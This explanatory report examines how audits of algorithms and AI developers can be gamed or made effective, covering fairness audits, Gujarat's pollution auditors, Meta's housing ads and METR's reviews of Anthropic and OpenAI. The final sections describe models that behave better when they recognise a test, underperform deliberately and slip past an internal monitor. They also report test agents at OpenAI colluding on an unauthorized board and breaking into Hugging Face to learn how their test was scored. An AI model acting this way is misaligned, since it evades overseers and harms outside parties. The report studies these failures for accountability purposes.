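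| Data and groups | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hateful posts, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

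The last row is so poor because the model's gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the list, so a few false answers were enough to hide the gap.

The improvement depends on how cautious the company is. The simulated company removes half of its gap in the ordinary audit, but all of it in the oblivious audit to improve its odds of passing. A company willing to accept roughly even odds could remove only half in the oblivious audit too. It would then change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it using the known answers. But the oblivious audit would still be riskier, because the company would fail the fairness test itself about half the time.

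Godinot and colleagues describe their main formula as a lower bound on the number of false answers a company needs to pass the audit. But they prove only that this number is sufficient to pass with a given probability, so a company might need fewer.

The computing requirements are modest. In these tests, the company had to process twice as many cases as the auditor used. Fetching an answer took about a millisecond from the smallest database tested and 3.6 seconds from the largest, not counting preparation. Obtaining known answers is probably the larger burden. With five known answers instead of 50, the chance of detection in the first row falls from 90% to 21%.

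An oblivious audit can't reveal how the company treats people who are not on the list. The company knows the whole list, so it could treat only the people on it fairly. An auditor could avoid using a list by having the company run its model on encrypted queries, but Godinot and colleagues think this takes too much computation to be practical.

### How far to rely on disclosed information

An auditor can also ask the company for information, such as what type of model it uses or what data it trained the model on. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026), an opinion article, compares this approach with using queries alone. With queries alone, an auditor can use the same method on any system, but it needs many queries and is easy to mislead. With more information, it needs fewer queries and can sometimes prove that its estimate is reliable. But it has to tailor the method to the system, which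 becomes burdensome if the company keeps changing the system, and the result depends on the accuracy of the information.

Each fact that an auditor takes on trust gives the company another opportunity to deceive it. Yan and Zhang's method, for example, requires the company to declare what type of model it uses. If the company declares a simple scoring formula but runs a neural network, the auditor may certify that the gap between groups can't grow much when the company can widen it freely. Companies can also manipulate explanations of individual decisions.

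Le Merrer and Tredan recommend that auditors rely on as little information from the company as possible and verify it by outside means, such as a legal power to obtain data from the company's servers. This qualifies Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access, because a model's weights are good evidence only if the auditor can confirm that customers use the same model.

Partial disclosure causes a different problem, since it can leave auditors with questions they can't answer. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the platform from outside, using an incomplete copy of its code. Code can reveal things about how a system works that its outputs can't, but the audit also listed dead ends that outsiders could not resolve without X's engineers or its undisclosed settings.

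### Practical defenses

**Unannounced checks** make it harder for a company to report honestly only when it expects to be checked. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a figure 12 times over six years and overstates it by five percentage points. When the company knew which four reports the auditor would check, it told the truth in those four and the auditor never caught it. When the schedule was secret, the auditor caught both of the company's tested strategies in all 30 runs.

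But the simulated auditor learned the true figure whenever it checked, which a real auditor may not. Surprise checks also don't help if the company bases its report on too little evidence. With 1,000 records, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so an overstatement of five points stands out. With 100 records, the margin is almost 10 points, and the same overstatement could be due to chance. Requiring a minimum number of records would prevent this, but it would also flag honest companies that have few records.

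**Data from real users** can show whether customers get the same answers as auditors. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) simulated a company that gave auditors a special interface with altered answers. The company's real model gave women a favorable result at 24% of the men's rate. By reversing about a third of the women's unfavorable results, the company could appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The auditor could not have detected this by querying that interface alone, however many queries it made. When it compared the answers to 127 of its 750 queries with those from the version the public used, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time, even though it had to guess people's gender from their first names.

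This defense fails if the company also recognizes the auditor on its public site. It can also raise false suspicions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) points out that a chatbot's answers depend on layers such as search tools and personalization, which a developer's programming interface may not include. A delay between the two measurements can also create differences. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) recorded what automated accounts saw on TikTok in late 2024 but didn't query the platform's research interface until March 2025 or later, by which time users could have deleted some of the posts. If several groups pool their data, one of them may be working with the company, a risk that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses.

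**Commitment to a fixed model** prevents a company from quietly replacing the model that the auditor tested, but doesn't prove that customers get that model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers services that resell access to language models. Such a service could send suspected test queries to the model it advertises and ordinary queries to another. The proposed test compares the service's behavior with the advertised model's, but can't verify which model is running. Cryptographic proofs can certify fairness on the data a company receives from customers, but they need the company's active cooperation and may require a lot of computing. A commitment also expires whenever the company updates the model, which a social media platform may do within days.

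**Penalties for false answers** matter because, without them, a company that expects to fail an honest audit has little to lose by cheating. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose separate verdicts for unfairness and manipulation, so that the law can treat them differently. The fine must be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If cheating saves a company €1 million and the auditor has a 36% chance of catching it, as in the credit card example, the fine must exceed about €2.8 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 2.8%, as in the hateful posts example, the fine must exceed about €36 million. A regulator would also need more evidence than one failed comparison before imposing such a fine, because the test Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used would wrongly flag up to 5% of honest companies.

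## Audits that changed behavior: Indian factories, face analysis and housing ads

Simulations can show which audits would catch a dishonest company, but not how real companies respond to an honest audit. The best evidence on how they respond comes from factories in India and doesn't involve AI. Two AI cases, a public test of face-analysis software and a court settlement over Facebook's housing ads, provide weaker evidence but are closer to the laws in dispute.

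### Auditors for hire in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly audit. A private firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules for auditors were strict, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, compared with ten for an online platform under the DSA, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of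 a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 (around $480) on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements soon afterwards. The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At plants under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of readings were within the limit and that 73% of all readings were between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat measurements, 59% of readings were above the limit and only 19% were in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, perhaps because making up a safe number was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

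### The reform and its results

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
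- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit, but the regulator could now tell fairly accurately from the reports which plants were breaking the law.

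Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore came from incentives that led the same firms to report truthfully, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that stricter qualifications for auditors would not have fixed the old system.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. The legal limit is 30, and plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191, so a plant could make such a cut and still be far over the limit.

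The share of pollution readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also make the effect look larger. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

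The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, fewer than 10% were that severe. The new incentives made auditors report more honestly, but plants cut pollution only if an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

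Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. It doesn't prove that a central fund would work alone, although Raji and colleagues cite it in support of one. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately.

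They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the backchecks might start colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI audits

Employers in New York and platforms in the EU choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did, which creates the same conflict of interest. The DSA's main safeguards are qualifications, rotation and limits on other business. Gujarat had the first two, and they didn't stop auditors from inventing data. Large accounting firms may have more to lose from a scandal than small environmental auditors, but Duflo and colleagues point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on reputation alone. If a regulator had assigned the auditors, X could not have chosen who replaced the auditor that criticized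 it.

Backchecks would also be practical for some AI audits. A second auditor could rerun a random sample of the tests on hiring software, using the same version and applicants. If the first auditor had used randomly generated scores, the two sets of results would differ, and that auditor would have trouble explaining why.

But the people who repeated the measurements in Gujarat knew what to measure and had the same equipment as the auditors. Two competent auditors of a recommender system may disagree about what to test. A regulator can pay a bonus for accuracy only if it knows the right answer, so it could reward an auditor for correctly counting how often a platform shows ads to minors, but not for correctly judging whether the platform has done enough to protect elections. It also takes longer to understand a platform than to measure a chimney's emissions. Duflo and colleagues suggest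 assigning an auditor for more than a year when the auditor has to learn the client's business first.

The reform did nothing about plants that ignored the law. About 30% filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the two systems. New York has the same problem on a larger scale, and better incentives for auditors would not help with employers that never hire one. New York's law also sets no pass mark, so even an honest audit would not carry the threat of a penalty, which seems to have changed behavior at the dirtiest factories.

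Under the new system, plants still knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days and switch them off afterwards, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during tests. The unannounced backchecks made this riskier.

### Naming companies in public

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. No regulator had ordered it. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese face-analysis service, and named all three in the results. They reported errors separately for men and women with lighter and darker skin, because a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group.

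Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test to see whether the publicity had worked. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, as Raji and Buolamwini found. The follow-up also covered two companies that the first audit had not named:

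| Company not named in the first audit | Error rate overall | Error rate for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

Amazon and Kairos did much worse than the new versions from the companies named in the first audit. Both companies could have read about that audit, so a general warning to the industry had apparently not been enough. The companies that improved were the ones whose customers and critics could look up their error rates.

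This comparison is much weaker than the one in Gujarat. The named companies were not chosen at random, and the comparison covered only five companies in all. Amazon and Kairos had no published error rates from the first test, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. Face-analysis software was generally getting better, and the named companies may have already planned their updates. They also knew what kind of test they had failed, so they could have improved more on those photographs than on the faces their customers analyze. Buolamwini helped run both audits, so she had an interest in showing that the first one worked.

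Still, all three companies made large improvements within months for the group the audit had highlighted. General progress in the technology would not obviously produce that pattern. Publicity is the most plausible cause, because the auditors had no contract with the companies or power over them.

The audit may also have influenced public testing. Raji and colleagues write that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tests face-recognition products, had failed to measure differences between demographic groups before *Gender Shades*. In later tests, the agency found that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. These tests covered a different task from the audit, matching faces to identities, which has more serious consequences when the police use it.

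Publicity works best when a company can fix a failure and then advertise the fix, but it can't settle whether anyone should use the product. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how Clearview had collected its face images, over which it faced legal action in several places. Publicity also fades unless someone repeats the test, and no law required anyone to repeat this one.

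### How Meta's housing ads became a court case

Advertisers on Facebook set the audience an ad may reach, and Meta's software selects who in that audience sees it. The software favors people it predicts will respond, so an ad can go mostly to one race or sex even if the advertiser did not ask for that. Outside researchers demonstrated this by running pairs of ads with the same targeting and comparing who saw them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this work, which found skewed delivery by race and sex and possible violations of discrimination law in ads for jobs and education.

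Meta had already agreed to change its advertising tools in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. But when researchers later audited a replacement tool called Special Ad Audiences, they found that demographic bias persisted.

The US government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and the parties settled within a week. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. That sum is trivial for Meta. The more important terms required it to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a system to reduce the skew in ad delivery, with numerical targets overseen by a court.

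The targets use a measure called variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the gap between the group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's actual audience

Both shares are based on impressions, the number of times people see an ad. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. Suppose this audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the ad's actual audience is 30%, 20%, 42% and 8%. The gaps are 10, 0, 8 and 2 points. The variance is half their total, or 10%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to remove the skew.

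Meta's Variance Reduction System works through the automatic auction that decides which ad a person sees. An ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a rating of the ad's quality. While a housing ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for different viewers to reduce it. The system is not given any individual's race or sex. Meta measures variance using the sex that users state and estimates of their race based on surname and zip code. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta reports significant improvements in simulations and live tests.

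### Targets, and who checked them

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay below a given variance. Meta exceeded all eight targets from May to August 2024, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance.

| Maximum variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: target | Result |
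|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse was less independent than the auditors in the Gujarat trial. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals Meta supplied for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data, but did not run any ads itself. It calculated that the flaws it had noticed in Meta's real data, such as samples that were too small, could not have pushed the results below the targets.

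Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system with 36 pairs of ads for products and services such as golf, insurance and university courses. The two ads in each pair were the same except that the researchers declared one to be a housing ad, which switched the system on. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system had less to correct for sex, since the variance was already below 5% without it in 15 of the 18 pairs that tested it.

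These figures need some caution because the researchers could not see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline. They estimated it by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads will naturally look close to it. The raw numbers are more convincing. An ad for a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women had an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system, and about 43–44% Black with it in all three repetitions.

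Meta had adopted the system voluntarily for job and credit ads. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, not far from the result without the system. Meta says it uses the same framework for all three kinds of ads, but only housing ads had a binding target. The comparison covers one ad and three audiences, so it is not conclusive, but it suggests that the target mattered more than whether Meta had the technology.

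### What the target left out

Meta's system reduced the skew partly by showing ads to fewer people. On the same budget, ads reached about 10% fewer people with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. An apartment ad could therefore be shown more equally without reaching any more Black users.

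This cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split an ad's budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate ad for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group, at lower cost, than Meta's system did. Many advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes.

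The settlement also allows results that few people would call fair. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the impressions count as balanced. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 19% are allowed to exceed the 10% limit on racial variance, and these could be the largest ads. Imana and colleagues had no such data for housing ads, but in a set of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. They don't show that Meta took advantage of either gap, but Guidehouse's check of the targets would not have detected it.

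The Justice Department's summary of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Court oversight was due to continue until June 27, 2026, so those reports don't cover its last 22 months. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta no longer has a duty under it to meet the targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The outside test from 2025 gives a reason to worry about housing ads without those targets, because the system did little for job and credit ads, where Meta was free to set its own goals.

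### Are these only the successes?

These episodes may be well known because something changed, since audits that companies ignore rarely get follow-up papers. Critics found the same fault in Power's book, except that he had collected failures. For every audit like *Gender Shades*, there may be dozens that changed nothing, so these episodes can't show how often audits work.

The Gujarat trial is the least vulnerable to this objection, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system and the researchers would have had a result to report whether or not it worked. It also documented a failure, since the ordinary audits in the comparison group were mostly useless. But the setting was favorable, because the regulator was willing to experiment on its own system and already punished serious polluters. In the year before the trial, it cut off water or power at about 10% of the plants. Where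 regulators rarely punish polluters, honest reports might have no effect on pollution.

The counterexamples in Meta's case, the 2019 settlement and the job and credit ads, make it more credible that a binding target on the outcome changed the delivery of housing ads. But getting that target took years of outside research, a federal investigation and a lawsuit, and few AI audits have similar backing. The objection weakens the case for publicity most, because the only comparison there is with two companies whose earlier performance nobody had measured.

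The three episodes also differ in how close the measured change was to the harm. Duflo and colleagues measured the pollution itself. Raji and Buolamwini measured errors on test photographs. In Meta's case, the measurements covered who saw an ad, but neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues examined who went on to rent or buy a home.

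## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A frontier model can do damage before any customer uses it, because the developer's own staff and automated agents work with it first. Outside reviewers therefore need access to the company's internal operations, and so far they have mostly got it by invitation.

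Most of the public evidence about these reviews comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 it investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### What a reviewer examines

A reviewer can test a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Models may recognize a test and behave better than usual, so a passed test is weak evidence of safety unless the reviewer has reason to think the model couldn't tell it was being tested. METR looked for a related problem, deliberate underperformance, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It had an AI system read the model's reasoning for signs of this and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes both as useful. But the first check depends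 on whether the model's written reasoning is reliable, and the second on whether the company answers truthfully.

Reviewers can also test a company's safeguards. During a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

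A third kind of review assesses what the company says about its own risks. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to evidence the public can't see. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up if the developer had tried to game the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risks from agents they use internally.

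The verdicts have varied. In March, METR (2026) found that another sabotage report generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access, whereas X had replaced the auditor that criticized it.

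### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI in California, New York and the EU mostly leave the choice of an outside reviewer to the developer.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to involve any. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
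- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach closely.
- **The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI** goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and the AI Act itself lets a company evaluate its own models.
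- **The European Commission** has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. As The Next Web reported that month, it can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

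Only the Commission's power lets an outsider insist on an examination that the company doesn't want. The Commission may investigate, but it doesn't have to examine every model or do so every year, as auditors must for large platforms. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also made a political pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

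METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can drop part of a voluntary review before it is finished. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could disclose the decision but could not reverse it.

### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

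METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that a company's models improve faster than regulators, or the company itself, can prepare for them. No test of a released product would reveal this risk.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, computing power, headcount and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR's staff did not try the unreleased models themselves and had not asked to. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly for data analysis.

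The public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on this index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
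| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using secret evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later one look faster than it was. A reader who saw only the first three rows could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, but would have trouble arguing for a doubling. METR's final figure depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

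METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of it. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not extend to more complex work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress would matter. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted material. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root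 of labor, so labor must increase four to nine times. Cotra guesses that the required increase is now about tenfold, because improvements are getting harder to find.

In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, though the result seems to agree with Cotra's figure. Employees answered with emoji, and people may feel much more productive without the company's models improving any faster. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it can't serve as a check on that estimate.

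### What the August report left out

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two therefore matters under the company's own rules.

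In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press reports such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. The company's central estimate there was just under two. It thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR also calculated from other numbers in that version that one leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

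METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read the later assessment and thinks the company has crossed it.

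Anthropic's published sentence accurately reported its central estimate but was misleading about how sure the company was, and nobody outside could have noticed without seeing the private version. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review was not solely responsible for the change, since Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the filing, in the same week as the review, that it might meet the threshold imminently. Still, the review gave the public a reason to doubt the August wording before the company revised its position.

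### Secrecy and who should see the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It says the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks that bear on whether the acceleration will continue. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

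Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If the worry is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing the methods that sped it up would add to the problem, and developers with weaker safeguards could use them. Anthropic also argues that some safety information would help malicious actors. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

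Sharing secrets with reviewers also carries a risk, because every organization that holds them is another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

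These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but weaker reasons to keep it from public officials who would hold it in confidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, while accepting that secrecy "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that objections to publishing the report don't apply to sharing it with a committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but suggests that the US Congress subpoena the original.

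An outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous and how much is merely valuable to Anthropic, which also called it "highly commercially sensitive" in its letter to Byrne. A second reviewer could reduce the need for trust without making the material public. In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. Another evaluator could likewise study the redacted evidence and announce whether it also arrives at a figure near two. The two reviewers might disagree for good reasons, since METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and its own team was not unanimous, but the public would learn from a disagreement too.

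### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

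OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate on its premises. They agreed on seven questions, six of which resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behavior. The investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well the company responded, and a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

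| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How agents behaved in one incident | How much AI was speeding up research |
| Time | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' work and 70,000 messages and files | Internal measurements and about 15 interviews |
| Could METR run the main models? | No | No, and it did not ask to |
| Important evidence kept from the public | Little beyond what the report notes | Most of what METR found most informative |

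Within its narrow scope, the investigation was unusually good at checking whether the company's data were complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this search could miss agents that behaved differently, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 records from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It estimated that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Guidehouse made no comparable check when it reviewed Meta's housing ads, and recalculated results from totals that Meta supplied.

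The analysis itself was less reliable. Many of the records were far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Some of the agents that had used the message board ran on the same model. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Relying on the company's own product to read the evidence is awkward for an outside reviewer, although METR says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

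METR also had less access than it thinks such investigations need. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI it interviewed nine researchers but could not run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

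METR took no payment, which removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but a company can still choose a different reviewer next time. METR says its need to be invited back influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. In the Anthropic review, one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

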